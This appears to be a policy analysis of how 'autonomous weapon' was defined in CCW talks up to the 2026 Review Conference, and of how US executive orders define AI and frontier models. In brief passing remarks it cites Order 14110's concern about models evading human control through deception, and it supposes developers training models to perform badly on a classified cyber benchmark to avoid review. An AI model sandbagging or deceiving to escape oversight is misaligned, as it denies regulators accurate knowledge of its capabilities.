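The word "lethal" is in the expert group's name and mandate, and delegates have argued for a decade about whether it belongs in the definition. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025), an account of the September 2025 session written for the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will, lists the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine among those who wanted to keep it. Brazil, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland were among the many who saw no need for it. They argued that the laws of war do not classify weapons by lethality and that death, as an effect of using a weapon, is a poor way to identify one.

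The December 2025 compromise keeps the word "lethal", but its definition still covers a system that an army uses without killing anyone, for instance to destroy objects. Since nearly anything that explodes can kill, the word excludes very little.

Several governments tried to restore lethality to the definition in the UN expert group's last week of talks. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 31 August, Russia wanted the definition to require "causing death to a person". The United States and India preferred "with lethal force". China asked for a statement that the weapons are designed to kill people and can do so.

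These proposals would differ in how they treat a drone that searches for electrical transformers and destroys them without further orders. The Russian wording would probably exclude it, even if the power cut closed a hospital. Under the Chinese wording, whether it counted would depend on what its makers had designed it for, and they could simply describe it as a weapon against equipment. The AI Act has a similar weakness, because a system's high-risk status depends mainly on the purpose its provider states.

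The CCW faced a similar problem with its protocol on incendiary weapons, which covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. White phosphorus burns people badly, but armies that fire it say the shells are designed to make smoke, so the protocol arguably doesn't cover them. India told the August meeting that the word "primarily" caused the problem and that "designed to" would avoid it. Switzerland thought either phrase would shift attention away from what a system can do.

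Switzerland's side won this point. Before the group adopted its report on 4 September, the chair recorded how members understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern all of it. The group had considered definitions based on design purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. The resulting definition is functional, so a manufacturer cannot escape it by relabelling a product.

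### Two meanings of "identify"

Delegates disagreed less about "select and engage" than about whether to put "identify" in front of it. The July 2024 draft, quoted by the British campaign group Article 36 (2024), had only "select and engage". By November the wording was "identify and/or select, and engage", which Article 36 (2025) thought broadly right. By September 2025 "identify" had been removed, and several delegations wanted it back.

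They turned out to mean different things by "identify". For some, a weapon identifies a target when it recognises an object that matches a profile somebody has given it, such as a stored description of a tank. For others, identifying a target means drawing up the profile, so the weapon would have to work out for itself that it should attack tanks. Varella reports the ICRC's concern that the second reading would exclude many autonomous weapons, because they cannot set their own target profiles.

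The choice between "and" and "or" in the definition also matters. If the definition covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets autonomously, a state can take a weapon out of it by having people do one of the three. An analyst who marks every vehicle in a drone's video as a tank or a truck has arguably done the identifying, even if the drone then decides which tanks to hit and when. Italy said in August 2026 that it wanted the definition to require autonomy across all three functions.

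France warned that trying to define "identify" could fail in the same way as trying to define "lethality". The chair nevertheless put the word back in December. Reaching Critical Will reports that he also changed "user" to "operator" and addressed the ambiguity by adding a subparagraph under which a weapon still meets the definition when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. This makes it hard to read "identify" as requiring the weapon to draw up the target profile itself, since a person who sets the parameters has already done so.

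South Africa proposed in August that the definition require a weapon to "positively identify" its target. The delegation hoped to make such systems more reliable and their users easier to hold accountable. But the wording would have had the opposite effect, because a weapon that often mistakes tractors for tanks does not positively identify its targets. The least reliable weapons would therefore have had the strongest case for falling outside the rules. Schuett found the same fault in definitions of AI that require a system to achieve its goals.

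### Describing a target and choosing one

People are involved in every weapon at some stage, if only to build it and switch it on, so "without human intervention" has to mean without a particular kind of intervention. In August 2026, delegates debated a draft that was an attempt to specify which kind. Under that draft, a weapon is still autonomous if a person has only described the potential targets, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined "the specific target" or group of targets.

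The word "group" made the exclusion ambiguous. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tanks it finds in a valley over the next 24 hours. The commander has only described the targets, so the drone is an autonomous weapon. But "the tanks in the valley" is also a group that the commander has determined, so perhaps the drone is excluded. Pakistan objected that armies define groups by their characteristics all the time, so this reading would undo the rule by excluding the weapons that had prompted the talks.

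The chair suggested writing "specific group of targets". The ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to have picked out each target. Russia could accept the chair's wording but not the ICRC's. The position of "specific" would decide whether the definition covers a drone hunting tanks in a valley, which is about as central a case of an autonomous weapon as there is.

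China wanted to delete the sentence about describing targets because it feared the definition would cover ordinary missiles. The chair warned that removing any part would tear the text apart. The UN's disarmament office lists a separate paper, dated the same day, of the chair's suggestions on that paragraph alone (UNODA, 2026).

The chair kept "specific group of targets" and explained in his statement of 4 September that it means a group the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a category and the system decides which members of it to attack, the system is autonomous. The paragraph therefore covers the drone in the valley. Pakistan and the ICRC had wanted this, but the explanation is in the meeting's record, not in the paragraph itself. If states later copy the paragraph into a treaty, lawyers can cite the chair's statement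 to resolve an ambiguity, but a government that dislikes the statement will point out that it never signed it.

Brazil raised a problem that remains even when people choose a single target rather than a group. A commander might send a munition to attack a particular radar station, and it could circle for days before striking. By then, an ambulance post may have moved in next door. Brazil proposed excluding such a weapon from the definition only if people also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement", and Switzerland supported this. Existing fire-and-forget missiles would have stayed outside the definition, since they reach their target before much can change.

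### A mine, a gun, a drone and a screen

The following table applies each definition to four cases. Most answers are readings of the wording, because governments have rarely given official ones.

| Case | US directive | ICRC | China, 2018 | UK, 2011 and 2017 | UN text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No, exempt | Yes, a rudimentary one | No | No | Doubtful |
| Ship's close-in gun on automatic | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
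| Loitering munition that homes on radar, sent to search an area | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Software that recommends targets to a person | No | No | No | No | No |

A landmine has a kind of target profile, anything heavy enough to press its plate, and it engages the target without human intervention. It is unclear from the UN text whether a pressure plate can "identify" or "select" a target. This ambiguity matters less because mines already have their own CCW protocol, and China argued in August that the new rules should exclude weapons covered by existing ones. An anti-personnel mine also meets four of the five conditions in China's 2018 list, although the list was apparently meant for future weapons. The mine is lethal, acts alone, usually cannot be called off and kills whoever treads on it, but it does not meet the fifth condition because it does not learn.

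Many warships carry a radar-guided gun, such as the American Phalanx, to shoot down missiles in their last few seconds of flight. In automatic mode, the gun's computer decides which approaching objects are threats and fires at them, while the crew watches and can stop it. The US directive classes such guns as operator-supervised autonomous weapons and exempts them from senior review when they defend the ship. Russia's wording, "causing death to a person", would probably exclude them because they aim at missiles. But weapons designed to shoot down missiles can still kill people. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which do a similar job on land, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

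Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives onto any enemy radar that switches on. It is the clearest example of an autonomous weapon in the table, but one of the less worrying, since few civilians operate air-defence radars. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would let armies keep using such weapons against targets that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but has gone back to carrying passengers by the time the weapon strikes. The proposed rule would treat the two cases differently, although the definition covers both.

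None of the five definitions covers targeting software if a person chooses what to attack. France confirmed this reading for the UN text. But the person's contribution can be very small. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target that one such program suggested, an account the Israeli army disputed. The lender's clerk, who approves whatever the spreadsheet suggests, poses the same problem. If the rules are meant to keep human judgement in decisions to kill, a definition that excludes every system requiring a human click is too narrow.

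The answer changes if the screen is connected to a gun. Russia, France and the United States all wanted the definition to cover systems whose sensors, software and weapons are in separate places, and disagreed only about the wording. India worried that a reference to "technological components" might hamper civilian research, because most of those components also have peaceful uses.

### Does the definition have to come first?

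A government that does not know which weapons a treaty covers cannot work out what it would be giving up. Its navy, for example, will want to know whether a ban covers the ship's gun before its diplomats agree to one. Adopting a poor definition to advance the talks is also risky. Varella quotes Austria, which strongly favours a treaty, as warning that a low-quality one adopted for the sake of consensus could damage the discussion "for decades or even centuries".

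Pakistan argued the opposite in August 2026. It said that the paragraph describing these weapons "does not by itself prohibit anything" and that the legal consequences are set out elsewhere. Delegates had sometimes acted as though they had to perfect every word before agreeing on anything else, it argued, but no instrument under the convention had begun with a perfect description of its subject. States could adopt a workable version, keep the clause that allows later exclusions, and refine the description as they wrote the rules. Pakistan was more worried that a rush to precision would permanently exclude dangerous systems from regulation.

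Trincado Castán defends the AI Act's broad definition in much the same way. The argument works for weapons only while being covered by the definition adds few new restrictions. The prohibitions in the rolling text mostly repeat existing law, such as the ban on using inherently indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC wants a new ban on systems that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger, wording familiar from the treaties on mines. If states accepted that, the boundary of the definition would matter a great deal, even to governments that had been relaxed about it.

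The definition of an autonomous weapon and the rules for it have to be settled together, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions shows that this can be done. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many lie unexploded until a farmer or a child finds them. When the CCW's members could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing states to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 of them committed themselves to banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", without specifying which ones did. The draft that went to the final conference in Dublin in May 2008 still left blank the most disputed exclusion from the definition.

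The negotiators filled the gap during that conference. A weapon is not a cluster munition under the treaty if it meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each can destroy itself electronically.
- Each can also deactivate itself electronically.

Negotiators first agreed that the harm came from wide, indiscriminate effects and unexploded bombs, which helped them check whether each weapon proposed for exclusion caused those harms. The chemical weapons treaty's general purpose criterion likewise depends on knowing the rule's purpose.

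The comparison between cluster munitions and autonomous weapons has limits. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions, but cannot tell from examining a drone whether a person chose its last target. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, so its supporters did not have to persuade the governments with the most to lose from its definition. The treaty also exempts some artillery shells because their submunitions search for a vehicle and attack it on their own. A treaty on autonomous weapons might have to cover those shells for the same reason, if the gunners had not picked out the vehicles themselves.

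### Is the argument about words a way to stall?

Varella suspects that some governments prolong the debate on "lethal" to prevent negotiations from starting, or to end up with a treaty that covers hardly anything. She observes that the word's supporters are the most heavily armed states and their allies, though she allows that some of them may have genuine technical reasons for wanting it. Her employer campaigns for a ban, but the pattern she describes is real. After ten years, delegates were still repeating their original arguments about lethality.

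In the final week of the August and September 2026 talks, supporters of a treaty, among them Brazil, Pakistan and the ICRC, also asked for changes to the definition. The United States thought the phrase "specific group" redundant but accepted it to help reach agreement, and Russia accepted it as a compromise. Stalling alone therefore does not explain the dispute over the definition. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had named the definition as a key disagreement and thought the negotiating group might well fail to reach consensus. Eleven months later, the group adopted a report that included a definition, according to the chair's statement to the committee preparing the review conference, recorded in another United Nations transcript.

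Agreement on the definition required concessions elsewhere in the report, where members disagreed about whether to have rules at all. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing because members could not agree on how binding it should sound, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. In March the United States had proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Turkey stated for the record that the elements created no new obligations and should not serve as a basis for a binding treaty.

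That suggests a way to test the stalling theory. If doubts about the definition held governments back, a definition everyone could accept should have let negotiations begin. The members had one by September, and the theory was tested in November.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on binding rules to start that year. Support had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states had declared in a joint statement that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70, including 66 members of the convention. Halfway through the conference, the coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument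 on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governed the weapons. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traced how the drafts changed. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relied partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings.

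| When | What the members would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", a protocol or an "instrument or instruments", all in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
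| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" even after the draft no longer contained a promise of a treaty. Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. Members accepted the last version on the morning of 21 November, a day late.

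None of these accounts suggests that disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous weapon" held up the deal, which is evidence against the idea that the lack of an agreed definition was what prevented negotiations. The earlier disputes may still have been sincere. A government can care about a treaty's wording and still prefer to have no treaty, and the same officials may have argued in good faith about drones while following orders about the word "negotiate".

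The word "elaborate" does not rule out a binding treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, at Russia's urging, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas the CCW's specifies an "instrument", which could be a protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write it. Members will decide on its legal form only after the drafting is finished, and any of them can then veto a binding instrument. The mandate also no longer requires the instrument to prohibit or restrict anything.

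The definition could still change. The paragraph agreed in September is "without prejudice" to future changes and exclusions. Pakistan valued this clause because it allowed states to begin work, but it also allows a government to reopen the debate over the word "lethal" in 2027, or to ask for an exemption for its own loitering munitions.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that it might fall short, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as Norway did with cluster munitions. They could start from the September definition and tighten it without Russia's or America's consent, but they would be writing the rules without two of the countries developing autonomous weapons.

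## "Artificial intelligence" and its replacements in US executive orders

A US president can adopt a definition by executive order, without the consent of Congress or any other government. Donald Trump and Joe Biden have both done this since 2019. One order defined AI as a category of federal spending, several borrowed a definition from a statute, and two introduced new terms for the most advanced models. In September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop calling the technology AI.

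### Whom an order binds

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes executive orders as directives that require people in the executive branch "to take or stop some action". A definition in an order therefore determines which systems agencies must test, buy or report on, but it does not by itself oblige a private company to do anything.

An executive order can bind companies only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the power to issue it. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, after President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court found that no statute allowed the seizure, and the owners got their mills back.

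Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 mostly gave tasks to agencies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying primarily to government. Two parts of the order applied to companies through older statutes. Developers of the most powerful models had to report to the government under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained large models, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Critics doubted that a law about defence supplies covered AI safety tests, but no court had ruled on this when Trump revoked the order.

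### Two definitions from Congress

For the term "artificial intelligence" itself, the drafters of orders have usually borrowed from Congress, which has written two definitions. The older is section 238(g) of the defence act for fiscal year 2019. It lists five things that count as AI:

- A system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves when given data.
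- A system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
- A system designed to think or act like a human, including a neural network.
- A set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task.
- A system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning and deciding.

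This definition resembles a textbook's survey of rival definitions of AI, and a system that meets any one of them qualifies. It is so broad that it arguably covers a thermostat, which copes with unpredictable weather without human oversight. But Congress wrote it for a section that told the Pentagon to coordinate its work on AI, and the breadth harms nobody when the definition only sets a coordinator's remit.

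The newer definition is in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)). Its first sentence is almost word for word the OECD's 2019 definition, covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Under the second sentence, these systems take in information about an environment, turn it into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate options.

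| | Section 238(g) | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Five alternatives, introduced by "includes" | One definition, introduced by "means" |
| Main test | Learning, or resemblance to human thought or rational action | Predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives |
| Techniques named | Machine learning, neural networks | None |
| Lender's regression | Yes, it learns from data | Yes |
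| Expert system with rules written by people | Probably | Doubtful |

It is unclear whether the expert system counts as AI under the newer definition because of the word "automated". An OECD expert group had used a longer version of the sentence containing that word, which also allowed people to build the model by hand. Congress left that option out. If the sentence sets a condition, the lender's regression is AI, because a computer worked out the weights from old loans, while the expert system is not, because specialists supplied the rules. The European Commission gives the opposite answer in both cases. If the sentence only describes typical AI systems, the first sentence of the definition is the only test, and it excludes so little that a payroll program could count as AI.

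The newer definition is also out of date. Congress has not followed the OECD's 2023 revision, so the statute still does not list "content" among an AI system's outputs. An essay written by a chatbot is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, although the model produces it by predicting one piece of text after another. Biden's drafters avoided this uncertainty by defining "generative AI" separately.

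Trump's order of February 2019 predated the newer definition and did not use the older one, which was then six months old. It instead defined AI as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", followed by a list that included research, prototypes and data sets. This definition is circular, but the order was mainly about giving AI priority in research budgets, and officials who already labelled some of their spending as AI could apply it.

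His order of December 2020 set principles for agencies' own use of AI and required them to publish inventories of the systems they used. It adopted section 238(g) only "as a reference point" and left the White House budget office to refine it. It also exempted AI built into common commercial products such as word processors. The drafters therefore reduced the over-inclusion with an exception based on use instead of a narrower definition.

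To compile the inventories, agencies had to decide whether simple statistics counted as AI. In guidance issued in March 2024, the budget office told them that no system was too simple to qualify, even if it had few parameters or was trained on little data. Systems that only follow rules written by people did not count. An American agency that used the lender's spreadsheet would therefore have had to treat it as AI. A year later, the European Commission reached the opposite result when interpreting a definition that also derives from the OECD's. A mistake matters less in the American case because an agency that lists one regression too many has usually done only a little unnecessary paperwork.

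Orders since then have used the definition in 9401(3). Biden's 2023 order and Trump's order of 23 January 2025 both did so, although the two presidents disagreed about most of AI policy. The definitions section of Trump's order is a single sentence that refers to the statute (Federal Register, 2025).

### What counted as a "dual-use foundation model"

A definition that covers both a regression and ChatGPT is no use for singling out dangerous models. Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), therefore added the term "dual-use foundation model" and described it at length. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" and be applicable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose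 a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, for powerful cyberattacks;
- evading human control through deception.

The definition covered any model that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, so a developer could not claim an exemption based on safety training that users might remove. It also covered models with safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities. The European Commission later took the same position on models with systemic risk.

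The developers' reports were due to start within 90 days, and officials had no agreed test for any of these capabilities. The order therefore required the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions and keep them up to date. Until it did, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was primarily biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins.

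*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this arrangement to the relationship between a statute and a regulation. The description, like a statute, states the government's concern. Commerce would then have written the equivalent of a regulation, with wide discretion over which technical conditions to use. The placeholder let reporting begin before Commerce had done this. On this reading, 10²⁶ was the only test for general-purpose models, so a model below it was exempt from the duties however dangerous it was.

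Many models meet one definition but not the other. GPT-4, the best-known model when Biden signed the order, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to outside estimates, so the general threshold was about five times the compute used for any widely known model at the time. The table applies both definitions to four cases, two of them hypothetical.

| Model | Capability description | Placeholder |
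|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Only if tests show high performance at a dangerous task | No |
| ESM3, a protein model of 2024, about 10²⁴ FLOP | Doubtful, because its data was narrow | Yes |
| Language model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP but poor at every dangerous task | No | Yes |
| Model with 8 billion parameters that excels at cyberattacks | No, too few parameters | No |

The small model that excels at cyberattacks is the most awkward case, because the parameter requirement excludes it even though the order names its capability as a reason for concern. A drafter who has described the dangerous capability does not need a size requirement as well, and adding one makes a capability-based definition depend partly on size, which is a proxy for capability.

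### A lower line for biology

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. Models of proteins or DNA are usually much smaller than language models, and all their training goes into one subject, so a modest amount of compute can produce a model that is capable in that subject. The threshold covered specialised models that the AI Act's rules on systemic risk do not. The Commission's guidelines use the figure 10²³ to help show that a model is general, while Biden's order used it to help show that a specialised model might be dangerous.

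The word "primarily" left a gap in the biological threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP on a mixture of 49 per cent biological sequences and 51 per cent ordinary text. If the compute divides in the same proportion, about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations are used on the biological sequences, which is 49 times the biological threshold. But the data is not primarily biological, so the general threshold of 10²⁶ applies, and the model falls well below it.

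The drafters closed another gap by counting "integer or floating-point operations". Some chips can do part of the work with whole numbers, so a developer might otherwise have avoided the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The drafters were less careful in defining a floating-point operation as any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a value, and engineers who use the 6ND formula count only multiplications and additions. A literal reading would therefore give a higher total than developers normally report, which could matter to a company just below the threshold.

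For computing clusters, the placeholder was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre. A cluster that fast would need

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds

to reach the model threshold, which is about 12 days at full speed or three and a half weeks at half speed. The clusters were therefore ones that could produce a reportable model within a month.

The rule for cloud companies was aimed at foreigners training models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until Commerce decided what that meant, the rule combined the two numbers, covering a model if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met the speed threshold. The order therefore used 10²⁶ operations as a proxy both for dangerous capabilities in general and for hacking in particular. A foreign customer could also have avoided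 the cloud rule by renting a slower cluster for longer, without making the model any less capable.

### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order's definitions and its instruction to Commerce to replace the placeholder immediately lost their effect. In September 2024, Commerce had proposed a rule that required quarterly reports and kept the 10²⁶ figure for models, but it had not finalized the rule. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a new order requiring officials to review everything their predecessors had done under Order 14110.

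The definition in 9401(3) and a Commerce Department export rule survived because neither depended on the order. The definition is statutory, so only Congress can repeal it. Commerce had issued the export rule under a different statute in the last week of Biden's term, to control the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule remained in place until Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. Meanwhile, state legislators had begun to write the same threshold into their own bills.

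Congress could have given "dual-use foundation model" the same protection by defining the term in a statute. An executive order is quick to write, which suits a fast-changing technology, but companies have little reason to build their compliance around a term that may last only 15 months.

### A benchmark nobody can read

The Trump administration returned to the most advanced models on 2 June 2026 with Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order used the term "covered frontier model" but did not define it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Instead, the order gave officials 60 days to devise a "classified benchmarking process" that measures models' ability at advanced cyber tasks, and to set the level at which a model is covered.

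The decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. He must consult several other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the order gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The order's wording is slightly unclear about whether he only sets the threshold or also decides which models have passed it, but no one else has the power to designate a model.

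This definition is based on a single capability. Because neither size nor training compute matters, it could cover the small model that excels at cyberattacks, which both of Biden's definitions missed. It would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking. This limit follows from the order's purpose, which is almost entirely cybersecurity, but it leaves two of Biden's three dangers without a definition in any federal order.

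Developers of covered models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that get it ahead of the public. They can also help choose those partners. A draft had set the period at 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives had argued that this would slow releases. Officials must also help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, so that these organisations can find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

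The order, by its own terms, cannot be read as authority for any compulsory licence or preclearance, so a developer can legally ignore it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, find no penalty for doing so but warn that companies that don't participate may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration had required Anthropic, a leading developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies aware of this may feel some pressure to accept an invitation from the NSA.

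### What a secret threshold gains and loses

Secrecy makes the test harder to game. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do well on them for prestige, or badly to avoid a delay. Publishing the tasks may also be dangerous, because a realistic hacking test might use unpatched software flaws or reveal which defences the NSA expects to hold. The director can also adjust a classified threshold as soon as models improve, whereas officials who wanted to raise the limit on exported computers had to justify the change to Congress and then defend it against auditors.

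GAO's auditors could criticise the limits because they were public and Congress had asked for a justification. The NSA's threshold is secret, so outside researchers cannot tell whether it is too low and covers dozens of harmless models, or too high and misses a dangerous one. Officials with security clearances can still check it, but they are few, and many work for the agencies concerned.

Developers can no longer determine for themselves whether their models meet the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold and the benchmark are both classified, that officials will share the threshold only "as appropriate", and that companies want clarity while their models are still in development. The order does allow developers to ask. A company with a good relationship with the government can plan around the answer, but a start-up may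 not know whom to ask or whether asking is worth the trouble.

A secret threshold would probably be unconstitutional in a binding law, because people would have to guess at their duties, which the Supreme Court condemned in 1926. It is lawful here because nobody has to comply. Some critics want the scheme to become mandatory, but the secrecy makes that harder, because Congress would first have to require the government to tell at least the companies concerned what the threshold is.

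Much of the benefit of secrecy comes from hiding the test questions rather than the standard. Driving examiners publish what a learner must be able to do without publishing the route. The administration could similarly announce that a model is covered if, for example, it can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a major operating system without human help, while keeping secret which flaws the test uses. Developers would then know roughly whether their models were covered, and outsiders could debate whether the standard was sensible.

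### The August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework on schedule, by 1 August 2026, and went through it with companies at the White House three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that they did not intend to publish it, although the June order does not require secrecy. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that took part. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that companies officials had not briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to join. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry still did not know which models were included, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

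Outsiders know the definition only through unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities, and poses national security risks. The framework apparently does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" clearly. The review would involve officials from several offices, and the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

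If this account is right, the framework narrowed the June order considerably. "Closed-source" here means that the developer does not let people download the model's parameters, which has no bearing on how well the model can hack. If anything, a downloadable model deserves more attention before release, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards or see who is using it. The definition is deliberately under-inclusive as a way to find models that threaten the country's networks.

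The administration made the exclusion because it wants American companies to release open models that can compete with Chinese ones, and a review before release might discourage them. Its second reason is that officials cannot restrict a model once it is on thousands of private computers, but that is an argument for looking at the model earlier. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers a model that its developer plans to open but has not yet released. If an announced plan is enough, a developer can take its model out of the definition by announcing one, much as a provider's stated purpose can keep a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category.

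The requirement that a model be state-of-the-art is relative, like the AI Act's comparison with "the most advanced models", and is an equally poor guide to which models are dangerous. It makes more sense for giving officials an early look at new capabilities, since with 30 days and limited staff they will learn most from the newest model. It is not public whether the NSA's benchmark sets a fixed level or one that moves with the best models.

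### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the idea to Trump's speech at the UN General Assembly a week earlier, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Trump then held a poll on his social network, in which "super intelligence" received about 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, ahead of "superior intelligence".

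The order changes the term but not the definition of its scope, and it has little legal effect. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that, for the order's purposes, the new term includes whatever 9401(3) already covers. That arguably includes the lender's regression, which the European Commission does not regard as AI. Statutes keep the old term because a president cannot amend them, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants.

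The executive branch's new everyday word for AI already had another meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls it "an existing term of art". Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and most would not apply it to ordinary software such as a spam filter. In the week before Trump signed, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in the researchers' sense (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

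In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey advises organisations to prepare for two vocabularies, because federal documents will refer to SI while statutes, state laws, contracts and company policies continue to refer to AI. The two terms may not always cover the same systems. If an agency contract mentions "SI tools", the contractor will want to check whether the phrase means everything in 9401(3) or something grander. That will depend on whether the drafter referred to the order.

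The order could still change the law indirectly. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to submit proposed legislation with a federal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the existing statutory definition of AI. It is unclear whether he met the deadline, and the lawyers' accounts of the order mention no requirement that he publish the proposal.

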